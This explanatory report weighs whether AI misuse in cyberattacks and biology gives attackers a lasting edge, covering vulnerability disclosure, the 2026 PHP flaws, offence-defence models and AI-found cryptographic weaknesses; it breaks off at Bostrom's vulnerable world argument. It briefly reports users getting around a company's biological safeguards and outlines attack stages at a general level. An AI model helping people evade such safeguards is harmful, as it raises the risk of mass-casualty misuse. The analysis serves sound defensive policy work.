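# Whether AI misuse in cyber and biology could give attackers a lasting advantage, and what resilience would require

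## Attack and defence in software and biology

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Much of the concern is about cyberattacks, in which someone breaks into computer systems to steal, extort or destroy, and biological attacks, in which someone deliberately releases a toxin or a pathogen (a microorganism, such as a virus or bacterium, that can cause disease). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 50 experts, reports that many risk frameworks still assume that only a few well-resourced actors could do grave biological harm. Widely available AI models may be eroding that assumption, and they raise a similar worry about software.

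The first question is whether AI misuse could give attackers a lasting advantage, so that attacking stays easier than defending even after defenders have had the same tools for years. Specialists call the relative difficulty of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. The second question is what adequate protection would require if the advantage did last. An advantage of a year or two would be a smaller problem, since defenders could concentrate on getting through it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts of evidence up to December 2025, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cyber operations.

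### From flaw to attack, and from flaw to fix

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, for example, to run commands on somebody else's server. A vulnerability does no harm until someone builds an attack around it. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual stages of an attack. Attackers survey possible targets and look for a weakness in one of them. They prepare code that takes advantage of the weakness (an exploit) and deliver it. Then they keep their access long enough to do what they came for, such as copying data, wrecking a system, or locking its files and demanding a ransom.

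Some attackers don't need a software flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, includes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, so fixing software flaws would have done little to protect their owners.

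Developers usually fix a software flaw with a patch, new code that replaces the faulty part. Defenders are worst off against a zero-day, a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and they do not. It is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. Until a patch exists, defenders have to rely on general precautions, such as watching for intruders and limiting how far an intruder can get.

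Several parties have to act before a patch protects anyone. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a US centre that passes reports of flaws between researchers and software makers, divides the work roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw | Finder, often an outside researcher |
| Reporting | Someone tells the software's maker | Reporter, often the same person as the finder |
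| Validation and prioritisation | Analysts check the report and rank it against others | Vendor (the maker or maintainer), sometimes with a coordinator |
| Preparing the fix | Developers write and test a patch or a temporary workaround | Vendor; the reporter confirms that it works |
| Public awareness | The parties publish the flaw and the remedy | Vendor, finder, reporter and coordinator |
| Deployment | Someone installs the fix on working machines | Deployer |

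CERT/CC uses "deployer" to mean whoever must install the patch, such as a bank, a town council or a person with a home router. The vendor can seldom install it for them. Remediation, in the wide sense, is everything between finding a vulnerability and having the fix installed where it matters. CERT/CC uses the word only for preparing the fix, so a "remediated" flaw can sound closed when most machines still have it.

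A case from 2026 shows why repairing a known software flaw can take a long time. PHP is a programming language that runs behind some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In October its maintainers repaired two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traced one of them to a 2024 security audit, when nobody knew how to use it for this kind of attack. The maintainers also disagreed about the repair because some options risked breaking software built on PHP, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Then a security team called Calif built working exploits with the help of AI, and a review by AI companies in August 2026 made the matter urgent.

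*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers who read each security report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. AI can multiply the reports that reach such a group without adding people to review them.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) records that patches for four versions of PHP came out on 21 October. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. The maintainers knew of the flaws during those four days, so this was not strictly a zero-day for them, but it was much the same as one for website operators, who had no patch to install.

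Once the patch was published, attackers could compare the old code with the new to find the weakness. Mass activity began shortly after the release, according to Arghire, who also found many servers running outdated versions. Meanwhile, operators had to establish whether they used PHP, where to get the corrected version and whether the installation had worked, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) recounts. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. By the end of the month, Whittaker judged that the defenders had largely averted a wave of mass break-ins. That is encouraging, but these flaws were widely publicised among people who run websites, and a flaw in an obscure component would not have prompted the same response.

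### What a biological attack takes, and how societies respond

A biological attacker needs knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way for the agent to reach people. The attempt can fail if any one of these is missing.

Much of the relevant knowledge is in the scientific literature, but it is scattered and hard for an outsider to interpret. An attacker also needs equipment and biological material. The law restricts some of these, and the companies that sell them can refuse a customer or report a suspicious order. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and that written instructions convey badly. Living material varies, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Even a design that looks excellent on a computer is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, as the Congressional Research Service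 notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

Spread is quite different from these other needs. A toxin harms only the people it reaches directly, whereas a contagious pathogen, once established, passes from person to person with no further effort by the attacker. This is why a small group could in principle cause harm far out of proportion to its resources, and also why it could not control the outcome.

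Experts disagree about how firmly these obstacles hold. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues regard equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious barriers for novices. The Federation of American Scientists warns that fluent technical answers from an AI model may not turn into real capability, and that a bottleneck that holds today may not hold later. Both cautions seem right, and they matter more in biology than in software, where an attacker can test an exploit on a private machine and copy it freely once it works.

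The response to an outbreak begins with detection. Clinicians notice unusual illness, laboratories identify the cause, and public health agencies work out how far it has spread. A deliberate release may at first look like any other outbreak. BioWatch, a US programme that uses sensors to detect biological agents released in cities, has made the opposite error, raising false alarms over microbes that occur there naturally. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these alarms undermined trust in the system.

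The next defence is to limit transmission. Health agencies trace contacts and quarantine people who may carry the infection, hospitals isolate patients, and respirators and cleaner indoor air reduce how much of an airborne pathogen people breathe in. Several of these measures work before anyone fully understands the pathogen, which makes them valuable in the first weeks. Vaccines and treatments can do more, but usually only against the diseases they were designed for. If a suitable product is in a stockpile, the authorities can distribute it. If none exists, researchers must develop one, regulators must assess it, and manufacturers must produce it in quantity. Health workers must then get it to people who are willing to take it, just as a software patch must be installed before it protects a computer.

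### What AI systems add

By late 2026, AI systems can search source code for vulnerabilities and write malicious code. AI agents, which act over many steps on their own, can carry out several stages of a cyberattack with little human input. Defenders use the same abilities to check their own code and search network traffic for signs of intrusion, as GAO describes. In biology, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). More specialised models, called biological design tools, can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. AI also runs experiments in some automated laboratories with hardly any human involvement, though a design must still be physically made and tested before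 anyone knows what it does.

Security agencies have begun to plan on this basis. In May 2026, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI exposes hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises network defenders to review whether they can detect and contain malicious activity.

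Uplift, the increase in what someone can do with an AI system over what they could do without it, is a more useful measure of the system's effect than its capabilities. A student gains very little from a chatbot answer that a web search would have given in ten minutes, but the same answer may greatly help someone who would not have known what to search for. According to experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists, general-purpose models may bring more people up to a moderate level of ability, while specialised tools may raise the limit of what experts can attempt. The first effect increases the number of possible attackers and the second makes the most capable attackers more dangerous, so a safeguard that works against one may do little about the other.

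Uplift also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but users can sometimes evade these controls. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2026 disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that people had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm, so the episode does not establish misuse.

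Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its answers) and run or modify the model. Researchers and smaller firms benefit considerably because they can study and adapt such models and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the safeguards more easily and work offline, where no provider sees what they do. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer cannot recall the copies.

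### Prevention, deterrence and resilience

Prevention stops an attack from succeeding, or makes it harder to mount. In software, this can mean installing a patch before an attacker arrives. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they want. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires all recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that produce it, only from certified suppliers that make these checks. But the Congressional Research Service reports that AI may be able to design new sequences of concern that current screening tools would miss.

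Deterrence makes attackers less willing to attack, though they remain able to. A ransomware gang may avoid a target if its members expect the police to identify and arrest them. A government considering releasing a pathogen would have to weigh the risk of retaliation and the chance that the disease would spread to its own population. Deterrence requires that the attacker has something to lose and, when it relies on punishment, that the victim can identify the attacker. Open-weight models make identification somewhat less likely, because offline misuse is harder to trace.

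Resilience is the ability to limit the harm of an attack that was not prevented, and to recover from it. A hospital that keeps backups disconnected from its network can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. A country with stocks of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment can start treating people before it knows where an outbreak came from. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that strategy should not rest on controls over AI models alone, and some of them described early detection as a "no-regret" capacity because it reduces harm from many kinds of threat. Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, to include measures such as DNA screening that stop an attack beforehand. The narrower definition separates spending on prevention from spending on backups and medical stockpiles, which are useful only after something has gone wrong.

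## What it means for attack to have the advantage

How much prevention can achieve depends partly on how much an attacker would have to spend to get past it. The offence-defence balance can be defined precisely as that amount compared with what the defender spends, for a given kind of attack, aim and pair of actors. A kind of attack is offence-dominant if the attacker can succeed while spending much less than the defender. The ideas of offence-defence balance and offence dominance come from the study of war between states, and some of their assumptions fit software and disease badly.

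### From conquest to a cost ratio

Modern work on the subject starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how the steps one state takes for its own safety can threaten others. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find two ideas of offensive advantage in that article. One is that an investment in attack may achieve more than an equal investment in defence, and the other is that a state may gain by moving first. Most later writers have kept to the comparison of investments.

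Sean Lynn-Jones expressed that comparison as a ratio in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million on a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. A larger first number favours the defender, and an offence-dominant attack would have a balance of perhaps 1:10 or 1:100. An old military rule of thumb also uses 3:1, but to mean that attackers need three times the defenders' strength at the point where they try to break through. An attacker who can choose that point may manage with a smaller army overall.

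Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between this and Lynn-Jones's similar definition. Under Lynn-Jones's definition, the same ratio applies to every contest, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat one who has spent $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what a particular defender has spent, so it can change as the defender spends more.

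The balance between attack and defence often changes when both sides have more resources. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter one. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

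Both older definitions also assume that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that spending fully determines which. This fits the capture of a province better than an attack on a hospital's network, which may fail, stop the booking system for a day, or close the hospital. Investment also doesn't have to be measured in dollars. Military analysts sometimes count divisions, and for questions of strategy the most relevant quantity is often how much each side values what it gives up, which is hard to measure.

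### What "offence-dominant" leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, and they define it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The claim that "biology is offence-dominant" is incomplete because it leaves out all three.

Suppose a small group wants to start an outbreak of a contagious disease in a country with few laboratories and no suitable vaccine. If it could do so at all, it might spend a tiny fraction of what that country spends on public health. Now suppose a government wants to use the same pathogen to weaken one enemy's army for a month while sparing its own soldiers. This aim is much harder to achieve because the government cannot control where the disease goes, so it could spend a hundred times as much as the small group and still fail. The defender matters too, since the group's attack would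 achieve far less in a country that had already vaccinated most people against the disease.

The defender's spending is hard to define. The defender might be one city, a national health ministry or every health system that the outbreak could reach, and counting all of them makes almost any biological attack look cheap. Governments would also spend much of that money anyway, on influenza and food poisoning. Anyone who quotes a ratio of attackers' to defenders' spending should therefore explain whose spending it includes and how much of that is for defence against attack.

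A claim about a whole field can at best describe a typical attacker facing a typical defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish the balance between two particular states, such as England and France, from the balance in a system of states, such as nineteenth-century Europe. The European powers were at least similar to one another, but in cybersecurity the attackers range from teenagers to intelligence services and the defenders from banks to people with a home router, so an average over all of them would be of little use.

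People also confuse the balance with lethality, the number of people a successful attack kills. A very deadly pathogen could be so difficult to make that hardly anyone could attempt it. Ransomware kills few people directly, yet a gang may spend much less on it than its victims spend on protection. Estimating the danger requires knowing both the resources a successful attack takes and the harm it does.

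Dual use can also be confused with an advantage for attackers. A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, as a program that searches code for vulnerabilities does, but that doesn't settle which side gains more from it. First-strike advantage, the benefit of moving before the other side does, is separate as well, and Glaser and Kaufmann argued for keeping it out of the offense-defense balance. Someone who holds a zero-day has a reason to use it soon, because the software's maker may find and repair the flaw at any time. This is true even if the zero-day cost far more to find than it would cost the maker to fix.

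### Skill, organisation and the difficulty of the goal

Policymakers and analysts have often assumed that cyberspace favours attackers, and many have used this to argue for prioritising offensive operations. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) objects that this belief rests on neither a clear concept nor a measurement.

Slayton grants that there is some truth to the argument that attackers have the advantage. A large computer system has many vulnerabilities, scattered roughly at random. The attacker looks for some to exploit while the defender tries to patch them all, and the defender is unlikely to find every one first. The problem grows with the size and complexity of the system. But Slayton thinks this argument leaves out the organisations that build and run the computers. A software company can check for common errors before it releases a product.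 A defender has full access to its own system, while an attacker has only a limited number of ways in. A well-run organisation also scans continually for vulnerabilities and keeps its software up to date. She thinks the failures of cyber defence up to 2017 were mostly failures of management.

Attackers had also done well because their goals were fairly simple. Breaking into an information system can be cheap, but damaging a machine through the computer that controls it requires understanding the machine. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. It used four zero-days in the Windows operating system, but the main expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person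 without writing it down, so human spies had to collect it.

In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. By Lynn-Jones's measure, that ratio of very roughly 10:1 favours the defender. The attack set the programme back by less than three months. But both sides seem to have valued the programme at something like $10 billion a year, so the cost of the operation was probably not either side's main concern.

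For this reason Slayton includes benefits in the balance, comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's. A plain cost ratio is easier to use, because people can agree on what an attack cost without agreeing on what a nuclear programme is worth. But a ratio that favours the defender doesn't guarantee safety, because a determined attacker may accept the higher cost.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, reviewed the longer article behind this argument, Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* He agrees that skill deserves more study, but says Stuxnet was probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against a hardened plant with no network connection, where security cost relatively little. Slayton replies that an unusual case can be worth studying if it is influential, as Chernobyl was. She adds that other states also want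 to cause physical damage by computer, and cites the blackouts Russia caused in Ukraine in December 2015 and 2016. Stuxnet is still a good counterexample to the claim that cyberspace always favours the attacker, but Valeriano's objection makes it weak evidence about ransomware.

More data would help, but Valeriano and Slayton disagree about whether anyone can get it. Valeriano thinks public breaches and military exercises could supply it. Slayton answers that companies and governments hide many breaches, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. In 2015 she asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency (NSA) exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers had not counted, partly because counting would have distracted the attackers. Her own estimates for Stuxnet, one of the best-documented attacks, are accurate only to within a factor of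 about ten. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars lean towards thinking that offence has the advantage, but have reached no consensus. It sets that dispute aside and asks how AI might shift the current balance.

If Slayton is right about skill, AI matters because it can supply some of that skill to attackers and to small defenders who could never have hired an expert. It is less clear that AI can supply good management. A town council with no list of its servers, and nobody authorized to switch them off for an update, will still have both problems after it buys a better scanner.

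### A model of the search for zero-days

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a function. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's investment and S a measure of how well the attack goes. Then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect on average. Economists call F a contest success function. It gives the expected outcome for every pair of investments, and a measure of the balance is a summary of it.

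They propose two summaries. Ratio-for-success starts from a level of success that the attacker wants, S*, and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that would achieve it:

D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

This ratio divides the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a higher number means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's attacker-to-defender ratio of 3:1 becomes one third. Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes the ratio of spending and measures the attacker's expected success. If the defender invests D, and this is R* times the attacker's investment, the attacker can expect success of F(D/R*, D). When R* = 1, this is how well an attacker does against a defender with an equal budget. Either number can rise or fall as both sides spend more, a change Garfinkel and Dafoe call scaling.

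Their model of software applies the function to a search for zero-days. A system contains N vulnerabilities. An attacker and a defender both look for them, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average until none remain. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A), meaning A of them or all N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest. Since the two searches are independent, the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has missed is on average the same as the share of all vulnerabilities that the defender has missed. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that share gives the expected number of zero-days:

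E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7/10 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/10 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3/10 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, the attacker's discoveries increasingly duplicate the defender's. This pattern, in which growing capability on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, is called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

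The ratio-for-success follows the same curve. Against a defender who has put in 1 unit of effort, an attacker needs about 1.1 units to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs 2 units against a defender's 5, and the full 10 against a defender's 9. If the defender puts in more than 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough, because on average fewer than one undiscovered flaw remains.

A defender with a middling budget would still not gain by spending less. If the attacker's effort stays at 5, raising the defender's from 1 to 5 cuts the expected zero-days from 4.5 to 2.5. The middle of the table looks bad because the attacker's effort has grown as well.

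The choice of S matters a great deal. Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, which is sensible for an attacker who wants a stock of them, but some attackers need only one. If each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws, the expected number of zero-days is 0.9, but there is a 90% chance that the attacker has found the one flaw the defender missed. Against an attacker who needs only one, the defender gains very little by going from five flaws to nine, and gets nearly all of the benefit from finding the tenth.

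Real software may also have far more than ten vulnerabilities. If it has a thousand and each side spends 10 units of effort, the attacker keeps 9.9 of every 10 vulnerabilities it finds. Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that defenders seldom find the same flaws as attackers, so defensive searching does little to deprive attackers of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this at low levels of effort, but claim that it stops being true if the search becomes thorough enough.

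The simple version of the model assumes that discoveries are uncorrelated, that each unit of effort is as productive as the last and that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern, and that correlation helps the defender. If both sides use similar automated tools that tend to find the same flaws, fewer of the flaws the attacker finds will be zero-days. New code is a bigger problem, because defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. The model also assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it, although, as the PHP case showed, a known flaw can stay open for months.

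Garfinkel and Dafoe list three ways in which technology can shift the balance between attack and defense. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did, or change how an existing form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did. It can also increase the effort both sides put into an existing form. They expected automated vulnerability discovery to work largely in this third way, since better tools have the same effect as more effort. They considered the short-term effect ambiguous, because greater effort could help attackers while more overlap between the flaws each side finds could help defenders. In the long run, they thought defenders would clearly benefit if the tools became good enough to find the great majority of flaws. But the total number of flaws in any large program is unknown, so the model cannot be used to tell how close defenders are to that point.

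### When more effort on both sides ends up helping the defender

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, which has ten places to attack along a front and requires attackers to outnumber defenders two to one wherever they break through. An attacker with a small army can concentrate it, while the defender must spread out. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to prevent a breakthrough anywhere. With these figures and equal armies, that happens once the defender can fill every position to half its capacity.

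To explain what the two cases have in common, they describe an attack surface made up of separate points, such as stretches of front or individual vulnerabilities. Each side invests to cover some of these points. They give four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling, though the pattern can also arise without them.

| Condition | Meaning | Zero-days | Missiles fired at a ship |
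|---|---|---|---|
| Local defence superiority | An attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defender fully covers | Holds: a flaw that the defender also knows is not a zero-day | Holds: an intercepted missile does not hit |
| Defensive saturation | With enough investment, the defender fully covers every point | Holds in the model, where the number of flaws is fixed | Doubtful |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower investment, the attacker is likely to find a point with much weaker defensive coverage | Holds: separate searches turn up different flaws | Holds: interceptors sometimes miss |
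| Aggregative success | The attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one | Holds | Holds |

If neither side invests, the attacker achieves nothing. As both sides invest more, gaps open in the defence and the attacker achieves something, because it needs to succeed at only one point. At very high levels of investment, the defender covers every point and the attacker's success falls back towards zero.

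Missile defence fails on saturation. In the simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile which gets through hits the ship. If P is one half, Q is 1 and both sides fire ten missiles, five hit. If both fire a hundred, fifty hit. The attacker's expected success keeps growing for as long as both arsenals grow together. A defender could escape this only by firing so many interceptors that they formed a wall around the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. They think saturation is more plausible against swarms of drones, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate and each take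 on several attackers in turn, but they regard even that as far from certain.

### Applying the conditions to a contagious pathogen

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The application of their conditions to pathogens below is this report's own, and it depends heavily on what counts as a point of attack.

One option is to treat each possible pathogen as a point that the defender covers with a vaccine or treatment. Gap exploitation clearly holds, because many diseases have no good product. Aggregative success holds too, since a single outbreak is enough to do harm. Local defence superiority holds only in part, because an outbreak achieves "almost nothing" only if the vaccine works well and reaches most people, and few vaccination campaigns meet both conditions. Saturation seems the least likely to hold. The list of natural pathogens is long, and engineering could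 add to it, so a defender who prepares product by product may never cover them all. If this view is right, greater investment on both sides could keep favouring the attacker, much as it does with missiles.

The other option is to treat each opportunity for infection as a point, which the defender covers with a respirator, cleaner air or isolation of the sick. The number of people and indoor spaces is finite, so saturation is at least conceivable, even against an unfamiliar pathogen. No single measure stops every infection, but with contagion, unlike in the zero-day model, the defender can succeed without covering every point.

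Suppose each infected person would infect three others on average. If protective measures prevent 60% of those infections, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and 100 cases grow to about 620 after ten rounds of transmission. If they prevent 70%, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, and the 100 cases shrink to about 35. A modest improvement in protection can therefore stop an epidemic even if some infections still occur, whereas a single remaining flaw in software can be enough for an attack to succeed.

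In the zero-day model, an attacker pays for every additional flaw, whereas an attacker using a contagious pathogen pays to make it and to cause the first infections, after which spending more makes little difference. A defender therefore gains either by making those first steps more expensive or by stopping the spread afterwards. Stockpiling a vaccine against the wrong disease does neither, and it would make the measured balance look worse because the defender would have spent more while the attacker's costs stayed the same.

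The timing of defense also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round in which both sides use everything they have, but an outbreak goes through many rounds, and health authorities can add protection after it begins. Respirators that arrive in the third month can't prevent infections in the first. Whether attackers would keep a lasting advantage in biology therefore seems to depend less on how much defenders spend in total than on whether they can deploy broad protection quickly enough to push transmission below the threshold.

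### Encryption as the contrary case

Encryption can give the defender an overwhelming advantage. A key is a secret number that unscrambles a message, and an attacker without a better method has to try the possible keys one at a time. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys but makes only slightly more work for the defender's computer. If an attacker doubles its budget, the defender can offset that by adding one bit.

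The most widely used version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher the United States adopted in 2001, has a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all would take about 9 billion years with all the resources devoted to bitcoin mining in 2026, according to *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*. No plausible improvement in the attacker's hardware would come close to making that search practical.

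Even with encryption, a claim about who has the advantage must specify what the attacker is trying to do. The figure applies to an attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message and wants to read it by guessing the key. An attacker who steals the key or breaks into the recipient's phone does not have to guess it. Encryption therefore does not make the phone's own software defence-dominant.

The security of a cryptographic scheme also depends on there being no shortcut for breaking it, and AI has begun to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is meant to be "post-quantum", or secure even against a future quantum computer, and had passed two rounds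 of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that the model took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

Halving the number of bits cuts the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion. But the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that nobody had deployed HAWK, and that the attack still takes exponential time, so each increase in key size multiplies the work. Longer keys could in principle restore the lost margin, though they would make HAWK somewhat slower and less convenient. The other attack was on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, considered it minor because cryptographers routinely study such reduced versions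 and the attack would need an impossible 2^105 units of data. Neither result affected systems in use.

A more general challenge came in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the task of finding out whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical expression makes the whole expression true. It held that in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). A simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

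One can write the search for an encryption key as an expression of this kind, so a fast enough method for solving all such expressions would break nearly every cipher. But the refutation shows only that the time grows more slowly than exponentially, which can still be hopelessly slow. RSA, an older system that much of the internet still uses, has had attacks of this "subexponential" kind for decades. Its users responded by choosing longer keys. They had to lengthen them more than AES users would, but the defender kept the advantage against ordinary computers.

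The cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT work out what the new result would mean for "learning with errors", a family of mathematical problems on which much post-quantum encryption relies. The resulting note, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), derives an attack on one simplified form of the problem, assuming a theorem from the papers on the hypothesis. The saving comes from dividing the exponent by the square root of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly, from about 4.5 for a problem of size one million to only about 6.3 for size one trillion. The method's fixed overhead outweighs this saving at any realistic size. The note calls the sizes at which the solver would begin to help "astronomical" and does not claim a practical attack.

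The refutation alone therefore has no immediate effect on deployed encryption, but it removes a theoretical reason for confidence that no one will find much faster attacks. Other discoveries are more worrying. In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind post-quantum encryption. Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer with nearly three decades in the field, sees no immediate threat in the algorithm but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the result (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026).

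In early December the NSA urged government agencies and businesses to move to post-quantum encryption at once. AI companies had privately told the authorities about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). Government agencies added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the findings, which differ from the work Anthropic has published. It also rejects the claim that encryption has been "cracked". Outside cryptographers have given reassurances only about the published results, because they cannot check weaknesses that remain secret.

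Replacing an encryption system takes much longer than adding a bit to a key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for adopting them that run to 2035. In the meantime, an attacker can store encrypted messages and wait for a way to read them, and no later upgrade will protect those copies.

Defenders have so far been able to replace a broken algorithm with a sound one. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that breaking one algorithm is far easier than showing that all the useful ones can be broken, but argues that AI has a real chance of doing even that, which would leave defenders with nothing to switch to. No published result comes close to showing this. Until one does, an attacker who must guess a well-chosen key remains at a greater disadvantage than almost any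 other attacker in computing.

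## The argument that wide access makes defence harder

An attacker's advantage becomes more dangerous as more people can use it. If only a few governments can mount a cheap attack, other governments can watch them, bargain with them and threaten to retaliate. These measures work poorly against an unknown person acting alone. The argument that AI could make defence structurally harder starts from this difference.

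1. Some attacks cost far less than the defences against them.
2. AI spreads the ability to carry out such attacks to many more people.
3. Among a large number of capable people, a few will want to cause mass harm.
4. Governments cannot deter all of these people or stop them beforehand.
5. Defence therefore has to succeed almost every time.

Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth follows only if a single successful attack would do intolerable harm. Banks and hospitals already tolerate frequent computer break-ins, and nobody expects their defences to work every time. The argument is therefore more persuasive for a contagious pathogen than for most cyberattacks.

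### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the fullest statement of the argument. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been beneficial, and some have been mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

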